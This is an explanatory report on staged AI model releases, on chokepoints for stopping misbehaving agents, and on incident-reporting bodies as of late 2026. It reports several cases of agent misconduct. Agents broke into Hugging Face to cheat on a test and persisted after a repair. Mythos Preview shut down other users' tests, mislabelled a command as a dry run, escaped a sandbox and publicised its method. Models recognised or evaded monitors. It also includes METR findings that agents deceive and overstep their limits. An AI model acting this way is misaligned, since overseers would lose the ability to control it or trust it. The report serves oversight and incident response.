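Each new model also needs a new sample, because a clean record for one version is weak evidence about the next. For example, Mythos 5 behaved slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's behavioral tests.

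### Faults that appear later

An agent's faults may take time to appear because people change how they use it. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview reliable, so they gave it more access and checked on it less often than they had with earlier models. The first weeks of a release, when users are still cautious, may therefore reveal little about how the model behaves when hardly anyone is checking. A developer could extend the first stage, but it would also have to let some early users give the model as much freedom as later users will.

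### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The updated model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and several other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the effect of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

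The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease.

The A/B test was a canary stage. The fault was almost certainly present in it, and the sample was probably large enough to detect it. But OpenAI was measuring approval, and the fault was that the model's responses were geared too much toward winning approval, so the fault could make the results look better.

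The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored the results over the weekend, when it was too late to catch a problem in a smaller group first. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that free users got the old version back before paying users, and that ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time.

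The OpenAI episode lasted about five days. CrowdStrike withdrew its file faster, in 78 minutes, but OpenAI did not have to send anyone to repair computers.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for flattery and promised to let behavioral problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned an extra "alpha" stage for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback. Volunteers are not typical users, but their written comments can describe problems that a thumbs-up rating doesn't show.

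### Taking a model back

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a US government order, not because the models had misbehaved. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using either model. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone and left its other models running. It restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

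So a developer can withdraw a model even after releasing it to hundreds of millions of people, but doing so is disruptive. Anthropic objected strongly to the order and apologised to its customers. A developer that suspects a fault but has not proved it can more easily justify withdrawing the model from 1% of users than from all of them.

Withdrawing a model also does not undo what it has already done. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one test running on a server, and it shut down every similar test, including those of other users. Restoring an older model would not have restarted them. Anthropic therefore urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

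Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying the company's first open model in years, AiNews reported, saying that once the weights are out, "they can't be pulled back".

### Restricted access in 2026

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for cybersecurity work. About 200 firms had access through it by June, according to Fortune (2026). That month Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it considered strong enough for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports. Mythos 5, the version without some of those safeguards, went only to vetted users. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model, and organisations have to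 pass a verification programme to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in a similar way in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying users and developers due to follow within days. Only a small group of testers had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Governments can also ask for a restricted stage, as happened with GPT-5.6, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

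These stages mainly address misuse. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got Astra first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. That is a good reason for a head start, but it selects users for being trustworthy. A canary group has to resemble the users who come later, and two hundred security-minded firms are a poor sample of the public.

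Mythos Preview's record supports this. Its small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, while Anthropic's staff saw a few dozen significant ones, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. The difference probably reflects how many tasks each group ran, which versions they used and how closely anyone checked the results.

A developer can also expand an agent's permissions in stages. A company might let an agent read its files for a month, then propose changes, then make changes that an employee approves, and only later work alone. Software outside the model has to enforce each phase, because an instruction may not be enough. An early version of Mythos Preview was supposed to take only read-only actions, but it tried to post a comment on GitHub using a command it had falsely labelled a dry run. The system denied the command.

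Astra has a check of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may then review the action and let the task continue, but for developers who connect to the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially on long tasks, and customers who lose a day's work to a false alarm will probably ask for looser settings.

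Both companies also keep older models running. Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to the older Opus 4.8, so Anthropic uses its fallback every day and would soon notice if it stopped working. A developer still needs enough spare servers to move all its users to the older model at once. The older model may not be better behaved. Anthropic judged every version of Mythos Preview less inclined to take unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, but considered the newer model riskier because it was more capable and people trusted it with more.

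### Can a model tell that it is in a test?

A laptop with a faulty driver crashes whether or not it is part of a canary release, but an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In about 29% of the transcripts from their main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic researchers found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested, often without writing this down. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behavior so far. OpenAI lists the same problem among the limits of its alignment tests for Astra.

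This partly supports staged release, which observes real work, but developers can also make their tests more like real work. Anthropic ran a week of its staff's coding requests through Mythos Preview, and repeated some tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognising a test also doesn't always improve behavior, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face knew they were in a test and broke in to cheat on it.

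But a model that can recognise a test might also recognise a closely monitored first stage. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating details. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. This shows that monitoring may miss more than developers expect, though not that Astra would hide anything without being told to. If monitors miss nine cases in ten, the three million tasks become thirty million. For now, rarity seems a bigger obstacle than concealment, though concealment would make rare faults even harder to find.

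### Before the first stage

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the main model in the intrusion was never meant for release, so no release stage would have caught it. A developer may use a capable model internally, with access to tools and sensitive systems, well before any customer sees it.

Developers can also divide internal use into stages, as both companies have begun to do. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks. The group found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, in monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls this 24-hour review an important detail that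 others had overlooked.

Anthropic's explanation is that many of the worst behaviors were rare, its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and a one-day limit drew attention to blatant failures. Restricting the model to a few people also restricted the variety of work it did. Any first stage has this problem, because a smaller group limits the damage but also shows less of what the model will do. Anthropic plans to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside the real agent tools.

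OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it. It has also staged its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training after the intrusion, and a longer hold on its largest planned run while the company gathered evidence about the model's behavior from smaller ones. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a substantial overhead that a company in a race will want to reduce. Smaller runs may also fail to show a behavior that appears only in a larger one.

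Internal stages helped with Mythos Preview. Anthropic changed its training in response to what its staff saw, and found no equally severe misbehavior in the final version. But some outside pilot users had already received earlier versions, and some of the damage had spread outside the company. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a secured machine and send a message to a researcher. It did both, and also posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When CrowdStrike tries an update on its own staff first, a bad one crashes only their laptops. An AI developer's first stage needs much stronger containment, because a capable agent can affect people outside the test.

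## Where can a misbehaving AI agent be stopped, compared with a worm?

Staged release limits how many people a faulty model reaches, but some agents will still misbehave and need to be stopped. Each copy of a worm was a complete program, so switching off one infected machine did not stop the others. An agent's model, however, often runs on a different company's machines from the software that carries out its commands, and breaking the connection between them prevents the agent from choosing another step. Who can break it depends on whether the model runs on its developer's servers, on rented computers, or on machines that nobody has authorised.

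Suppose a travel company sets up an agent badly to compare hotel prices, and the agent sends a small booking site so many requests that the site fails. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar price-monitoring agent as an example of unintended harm. The booking site's operators can see the requests but not which company is behind them.

### On the developer's servers

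The developer can stop the agent fastest through the customer's account. The travel company's software sends an access key, a secret code, with each request to the model. The developer can cancel the key within seconds, and the agent then gets no more answers. This also stops anything else the company runs on the same account, perhaps including the chatbot that helps stranded travellers. Worm response had no close equivalent because worms had no accounts.

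The developer can also act on the serving system, which receives requests and runs the model. There, the developer can refuse one kind of request or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026 for other reasons. Withdrawal works even if nobody knows which account is responsible, but every customer loses access. The nearest counterpart is the seizure of Coreflood's servers. Investigators needed warrants to seize them because they belonged to criminals, whereas a developer already controls its own servers.

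Neither measure stops a program that the agent has already written and started. If the hotel agent wrote a short script to collect prices, the script would keep flooding the booking site without the model. The machine that runs the script is a separate place to stop it. If the travel company rents that machine from a cloud provider, the provider can switch it off in minutes, along with anything else running on it. Hosting companies had the same control over Rustock's servers when marshals came to seize them.

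The other chokepoints lie between the agent and the people it affects. An agent logs into other services with credentials, such as passwords and keys, and whoever issued a credential can revoke it. Hugging Face did this in July. Revocation takes minutes if responders know which credentials the agent holds, but it also locks out any legitimate program that shares them. The agent keeps running and can still do anything that does not need the credential. Replacing the weak passwords that Conficker guessed would have had a similar effect.

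The travel company can also block the agent's machine at the point where the company's network meets the Internet. This resembles the port filter that network operators used against Slammer, but the agent's requests use the same port as all other web traffic, so the company has to block the machine instead. That does little harm if nothing else runs on the machine. Blocking domain names, as the Conficker Working Group did, would be useless here because the only domains involved belong to the booking site and the model's developer, and both have many other visitors.

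If the agent spends money, its bank or card company can decline the next payment within seconds. Worms needed no money, so this chokepoint is new. Declining payments may block honest purchases by mistake, and it does not affect anything the agent has already bought, such as a server paid for until the end of the month.

Finally, the booking site can block the agent, much as mail providers filter spam. Any platform can do this without permission, but blocking protects only that platform, and the agent may go on to the next hotel site on its list.

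### On rented computers

The developer of an open-weight model has no serving system or account to cut off, but another company often does. Companies such as Fireworks AI run open-weight models for customers who do not want to manage the hardware. Chocron and colleagues treat these services like any other hosted model, since each request passes through the company and belongs to an account. The company can suspend that account as quickly as a developer could.

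If the travel company instead rents bare machines and loads the model itself, the cloud provider can stop the agent but sees very little of what it does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examined how much a provider could learn without reading its customers' data. From billing records and basic hardware measurements, the provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work uses. It would need direct access to the customer's code and data to see more detailed properties, such as what data went into a model.

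Heim and colleagues propose four roles for these providers: protecting AI systems from theft, keeping records, checking customers' identities and activities, and in some cases enforcing rules. They include disabling a system that behaves like a computer worm under enforcement, but the provider would first have to know about the system. In the case of the hotel agent, the provider would most likely learn of the problem from a complaint by the booking site, then have to decide whether to believe the complaint and cut off a paying customer.

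Switching off the rented machines is more thorough than suspending a hosted account, because it stops the model, the agent's software and its scripts together. But it can also interrupt the customer's unrelated services, and it stops only this copy of the model. Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential for such controls to work widely, since AI work could otherwise move to countries with less oversight.

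Responders can cut off the agent's credentials, payments, network exits and access to platforms, just as they can with a hosted model. These controls matter more here because there is no developer to call.

### On machines nobody has authorised

A model might also run without the machine owner's permission. Someone could steal the weights or put an open-weight model on hacked computers, or a developer's own agents could use the company's machines for something nobody there approved.

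METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment inside the companies that develop them. A rogue deployment is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Early in 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

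The agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. They also wrote out their reasoning on hard tasks, and monitors could read it. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately, and a model of that time could not have done the same work without such notes.

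METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. An agent could therefore start an unauthorised deployment for a mundane reason, such as needing more computing time to pass a test.

METR expected its conclusion to become outdated quickly and warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months. The events of July are roughly consistent with its judgement. OpenAI's agents got back into systems after a first repair, a kind of persistence, but they lost most of their access within about a day of the company treating the incident as an emergency. However, those agents were pursuing test scores and may not have tried very hard to stay running.

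The judgement also applies only to machines the developer owns. A company can search its own data centres and cut their power. If a copy were running on hacked computers in twenty countries, no one would have a list of the machines, and responders would have to reach the owners one by one, as they did with Conficker. In the meantime, they could still use the chokepoints the copy acts through, such as credentials and platforms.

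### The chokepoints side by side

The speeds below are rough estimates of how long each measure takes once someone decides to use it. In most of the earlier events, finding the source and deciding to act took much longer.

| Chokepoint | Who controls it | Nearest counterpart in worm response | Speed | Harm to others | What keeps running | Where the model has to be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving system | The company that runs the model for customers | Seizing Coreflood's servers | Minutes to hours | All users, if the company withdraws the model | Programs the agent has already started | Hosted by a developer or another company |
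| Accounts and access keys | The same company | None | Seconds | The customer's other work | Programs already started, and agents on other accounts | Hosted by a developer or another company |
| Credentials on other services | The service that issued them | Replacing passwords that Conficker guessed | Minutes, for known credentials | Programs that share the credential | The agent | Anywhere |
| Cloud provider | The company that rents out the machines | Hosting companies in the Rustock seizure | Minutes, or days if it investigates first | The customer's other services | Copies on other machines | On rented computers |
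| Network exits and domain names | The network's operator, and the registries | Slammer's port filter and Conficker's blocked names | Minutes for one network, weeks for many registries | Ordinary traffic on the same route | The agent, with less contact with the outside | Anywhere, if responders know the network or name |
| Payment services | Banks and card companies | None | Seconds | Honest purchases declined by mistake | Anything already paid for | Anywhere |
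| Platforms the agent acts on | Each platform | Spam filters | Minutes to hours | Users blocked by mistake | The agent, on other platforms | Anywhere |

A cloud provider can also switch off the agent's software when the model is hosted elsewhere, as in the hotel example. With an unauthorised copy, this role falls to the owner of each machine, who can switch the machine off but first has to discover the copy.

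### Scarce hardware, public services and unpredictable steps

Slammer fitted into 404 bytes and could run on any vulnerable machine it reached. A large model is much harder to move. If its weights take up 500 gigabytes, downloading them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 11 hours, and an office computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold about 3% of them at a time. To run at a useful speed, the model needs a server with several expensive data-centre chips. Such servers are far rarer than office computers, and their owners pay enough for them that they will probably notice a stranger using one.

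This is the best reason to expect that a large model will not spread like a worm. But it applies less to smaller models, some of which already run on a laptop, and it will apply to fewer useful models as small ones improve. It also doesn't apply to an agent whose model stays on the developer's servers, because only the lightweight software has to move. In that case the developer can cut off every copy at once, which nobody could do to Slammer.

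Conficker's copies had to find their author through domain names that almost nobody else used, so blocking those names did little harm to anyone else. An agent already has its task and may never need to contact an operator. It can store files and exchange messages with other agents through the same public services as everyone else. OpenAI's agents, for example, kept files in an account on an outside storage service. No registry would block a popular storage service's domain to stop one agent.

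This partly helps responders, because the company behind such a service can close one account without affecting the others. It also has logs and a legal department that responds to written requests, while the criminals who ran Emotet's servers offered neither. But responders may need help from a dozen such companies in a single day, and each has its own procedure for deciding whether a request is genuine.

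The third difference is that an agent's next action is harder to predict than a worm's. Researchers extracted from Conficker's code the calculation it used to generate domain names, so they knew months ahead which names it would try. Nobody can read an agent's next action from its model's weights. Researchers can run the same model in a similar situation to see what it tends to do, but the result depends on chance and on everything the agent has read so far, so a defence prepared for one particular action may not work.

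With a hosted model, responders have a record of the agent's reasoning so far, which they never had with worms. If the agent has written that it will try the package server next, responders can protect that server first. This works only while models write down their plans honestly, and only for a company that can read the record fast enough. A platform under attack by an unknown agent has no access to the record.

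### Whose agent is it?

The fastest way to stop a hosted agent itself is to cancel its access key. Only the company that runs the model can do that, so the victim has to identify that company. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and finding out who was responsible was a key need in shaping the international response.

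*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a tail number. An instance is roughly one session with one user. The ID could include or link to the name of the company running the system, its safety tests and any earlier incidents. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could point back to the first one, which would help an investigator who caught one find the rest. The hotel site could read the ID on incoming requests to find out whom to call.

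An ID is only useful if people can trust it. The paper warns that somebody could alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach a real one to a different agent. Digital signatures help with the first two problems, and existing standards for tying a signature to a piece of content help with the third. The paper recommends limited experiments at first, mainly where agents handle money or contact people, and suggests that services slow down agents without an ID instead of blocking them.

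IDs would help most with ordinary customers' agents, like the one that checks hotel prices. They would probably have done little for Hugging Face, because the company running an agent attaches the ID to traffic it expects the agent to send. OpenAI did not expect its test agents to reach the Internet.

Chocron and colleagues suggest a way to trace an agent that carries no ID. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, places a unique code in something the agent is about to read, such as a reference number in a support message. It then asks model providers to search their logs from around that time for the code. A provider that finds it can identify the account and warn the customer or suspend the agent. The researchers call the code a canary, but it is unrelated to the canary machines in a staged rollout. In their tests, simple codes identified the right session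 almost every time when the agent's operator was not trying to avoid detection. A second kind of canary, based on the meaning of a text, is designed for operators who are trying to avoid it.

The method's drawback in an emergency is that the agent has to keep running long enough to read the canary. Hugging Face understandably cut the intruders off as soon as it could. The provider also has to search the right logs. The main model in July was one OpenAI had not released, so searching only customers' accounts would have missed most of the agents. If someone runs a model entirely on their own machines, there is no provider to ask.

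Police and companies can usually trace a single incident today by combining records from several organisations. But Chocron and colleagues are concerned that each case takes a separate investigation, and that agents could cause incidents faster than people can investigate them.

### A separate entrance for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a wider set of shared systems that would sit outside the agents, as traffic lights sit outside cars. One of them, the agent channel, would give agents a separate entrance to a service from the one people use. This would make platforms and payment services much better chokepoints. If a worm spread from agent to agent through text or images, the service could close the agents' entrance and leave the other open. That would greatly reduce the harm to people, though it would still shut out every well-behaved agent.

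The channel works only if agents use it. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting them with simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that the opportunity might be short, because agents would soon handle websites designed for people. Agents have become much better at this since then, so convenience alone is now a weaker incentive.

They also discuss tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company. Banks already have to identify their customers, but many online services know a user only by a nickname. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's real name and reveal it only when there is a good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. This would help responders, but the information collected could leak, and whistleblowers would find it harder to stay anonymous.

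Safety certificates for agents are a more doubtful idea. Chan and colleagues cite the company TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

They propose cleaning up with rollbacks, which let a service void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback is useful even if only one company offers it, whereas IDs need wide adoption. The hotel site would have little to undo, but a bank might reverse a hundred mistaken transfers in an afternoon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats such infrastructure as increasingly important but describes the part that detects and remedies harmful behavior as less mature.

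### Do cloud providers know their customers?

A cloud provider that receives a complaint about an agent needs to know which customer is using the machine and how to reach someone who can stop the agent. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed bank-style customer checks for companies that supply enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Egan and Heim left open whether the scheme should also apply to large technology firms that use their own machines, a question that matters when an agent escapes from a developer's internal test.

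In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. In a March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI policy, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as unfinished. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate access to controlled chips through the cloud. The department did not consider cloud services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A contribution to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed customer checks, and that the bill had gone to the Senate.

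The department then used its existing powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published that November, restricts the supply of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

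These measures are meant to keep computing power from rival countries, and they fit runaway agents poorly. The travel company would pass every check. Heim and colleagues had in mind customers whose work costs tens of millions of dollars or more. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $17,500 a month, and one server may be enough to run a capable open-weight agent. A threshold designed to catch the training of the largest models would be far too high to catch that agent.

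Customer checks could still help after an incident by giving responders a verified name and a record of who used which machine. For this, a provider would need to check small customers too and keep an emergency contact for every customer. That would raise the privacy concerns that Heim and colleagues tried to avoid by concentrating on the largest customers.

Chip sellers may be able to impose such duties faster than a legislature. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), published a week after the November rule took effect, describes a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply smaller cloud companies that rented any capacity to Chinese firms. Sellers could also make an emergency contact a condition of sale, but they would have less reason to, because no rule threatens them with penalties over runaway agents.

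### If every other chokepoint failed

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers a far more extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens human life on a large scale. Vermeer examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice, and finds none of them reliable.

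The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Even then, nobody could predict the effect, because buildings shield the equipment inside them, and data centres may be among the better shielded. The pulse could also cripple the power grid, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.

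The second is to shut down the Internet. One approach would be to disable the root servers, the top level of the system that looks up domain names. Twelve organisations operate them, nine with headquarters in the United States. Many other computers keep copies of recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. Vermeer also doubts that a capable AI would depend on domain names, which exist for people's convenience. Another approach would require nearly all of the largest network operators to stop carrying traffic at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States.

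Physically disconnecting the network would be harder still. The Internet has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest would take other routes.

Any shutdown of the Internet would also do enormous harm to hospitals, banks, power companies and everyone else who relies on it. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from each machine without the Internet to coordinate the work. Sites that disconnected during the Morris worm outbreak in November 1988 had the same problem on a much smaller scale.

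The third measure is to release other software to use up the computing power the AI needs or to find and delete it. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two, but no such tool exists, and a program strong enough to defeat the AI might itself be hard to control. Even Welchia, a far simpler program, did a lot of damage while trying to patch machines against Blaster.

Vermeer concludes that preventing such a crisis is paramount, and that governments should plan with other countries and companies in advance, because existing agreements would allow many local responses instead of one desperate global one. He does not analyse local measures, but notes that where responders can identify specific targets, a measure such as cutting the power to a group of data centres would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

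## Who receives reports of AI incidents and coordinates the response today?

As of December 2026, no single body receives reports of AI incidents or coordinates the response. About ten public offices and industry groups each do part of the work, and most deal with attacks on AI systems or with software flaws. Until October, US agencies had no name for cases in which an AI system carries out the attack, like the one at Hugging Face. Developers can choose whether to report these cases.

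### Attacks on AI systems

In 2023 the Software Engineering Institute, which also runs CERT/CC, founded the AI Security Incident Response Team. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team draws on experts from across the university. Anyone who discovers a flaw in an AI system or an attack on one can report it through CERT/CC's web form.

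If a customer finds that a sentence hidden in a document makes a bank's chatbot reveal other people's account details, the team is well placed to handle the problem through coordinated disclosure, as CERT/CC does with flaws in other software. The team is less useful to a company under attack from an unknown agent, because the company needs to find whoever is running the agent. Like CERT/CC, the team can advise but cannot give orders.

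CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has concentrated on rehearsal. In 2024 it held two tabletop exercises, in which AI companies, government agencies and foreign partners talked through an imagined incident. The second tested a draft playbook for sharing information, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, and the agency published the playbook in January 2025. The exercises covered cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system", which could include attacks by an AI agent. But the second exercise included operators of critical infrastructure who were adding AI to their own systems, and they were presumably worried mainly about attacks on that AI.

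The White House announced a third scheme, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in the same week that Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. AI models had become good at finding such flaws, and officials feared that criminals would use the models against banks, hospitals and power companies. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that AI developers and providers of essential services share the flaws they have found through the clearinghouse to avoid duplicating work. President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director's office to set it up. Developers of open-weight models take part, though the White House did not name them.

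A clearinghouse of this kind makes attacks harder whether a person or an agent carries them out. But it shares information about flaws, so it would not have told Hugging Face whose agents were in its systems.

Companies also share information through voluntary schemes. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, agreed to share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE list, collects anonymised reports of attacks on AI systems.

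### When the AI system is the attacker

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of the form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications, and the incident involved no break-in.

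Such a case does not fit the usual definition of a cybersecurity incident, in which somebody compromises a computer or its data. That month the NSA, CISA and the standards agency NIST published voluntary guidance that calls it a control incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the term covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The AI system is the source of a control incident. If the target is a computer or its data, the event is also a cybersecurity incident, as the intrusion into Hugging Face was.

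The definition excludes cases in which an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause of the agent's behavior. It covers incidents that affect nobody outside the company, so OpenAI would have had something to report in May, when its agents first reached the Internet through the package server. The guidance also covers near-misses, events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

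Developers can share both kinds of event with NIST, the NSA and CISA. The guidance also recommends that developers keep logs that an agent cannot alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting. OpenAI's failed repair in early July showed the value of strengthening controls before a restart. But none of the three agencies regulates AI developers, and companies are not legally required to follow the guidance.

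### A task force without CISA

On 4 October President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's term for AI. According to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

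After Anthropic's disclosures, the task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The consequences for a company that did not comply are unclear. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) had found in September that no federal law generally requires developers to disclose dangerous behavior that has not yet caused concrete harm. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, to design a reporting process. In mid-November he was still describing progress on national standards for it, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

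CISA has had no visible part in the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' concern that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. The concern is reasonable, since CISA already knows many of these operators, and a hospital that notices a strange intrusion is more likely to call someone it knows. It is also odd that CISA helps write the guidance on control incidents and receives reports of them while another group designs the national process.

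The White House has also obtained voluntary commitments from the companies. Under the Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report of 3 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The safety teams could be useful to responders if each can be reached by phone at any hour and has the authority to stop a model. Auditors could check both conditions but cannot help much during an incident.

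### The EU and the United Kingdom

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers behind it. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from a developer, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect two weeks after OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. A withdrawal order would have been little use anyway, because most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

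The UK AI Security Institute tests models and publishes what it finds, including the report on its own agents' misconduct in July. It is not a regulator and has no general power to make a developer report an incident or stop a model. A British company that found an intruder in its systems would call the National Cyber Security Centre, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

| Body | What it accepts | What it can do | Does it cover attacks by AI? |
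|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Incident Response Team | Attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | Analyse, coordinate repairs, advise | Not its main purpose |
| CISA | Cyber incidents and, since October 2026, control incidents | Warn, advise and help; give orders to civilian federal agencies | Yes, if somebody reports them |
| White House clearinghouse | Software flaws found by AI | Share information among members | Only by making them harder |
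| White House task force | Its reporting process is still in preparation | Coordinate agencies, press companies | Yes, as planned |
| UK AI Security Institute | No general reporting duty | Test models, publish findings | Yes, in its own tests |
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | Investigate; the Commission can fine developers and restrict models | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |

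### What does the law require developers to report?

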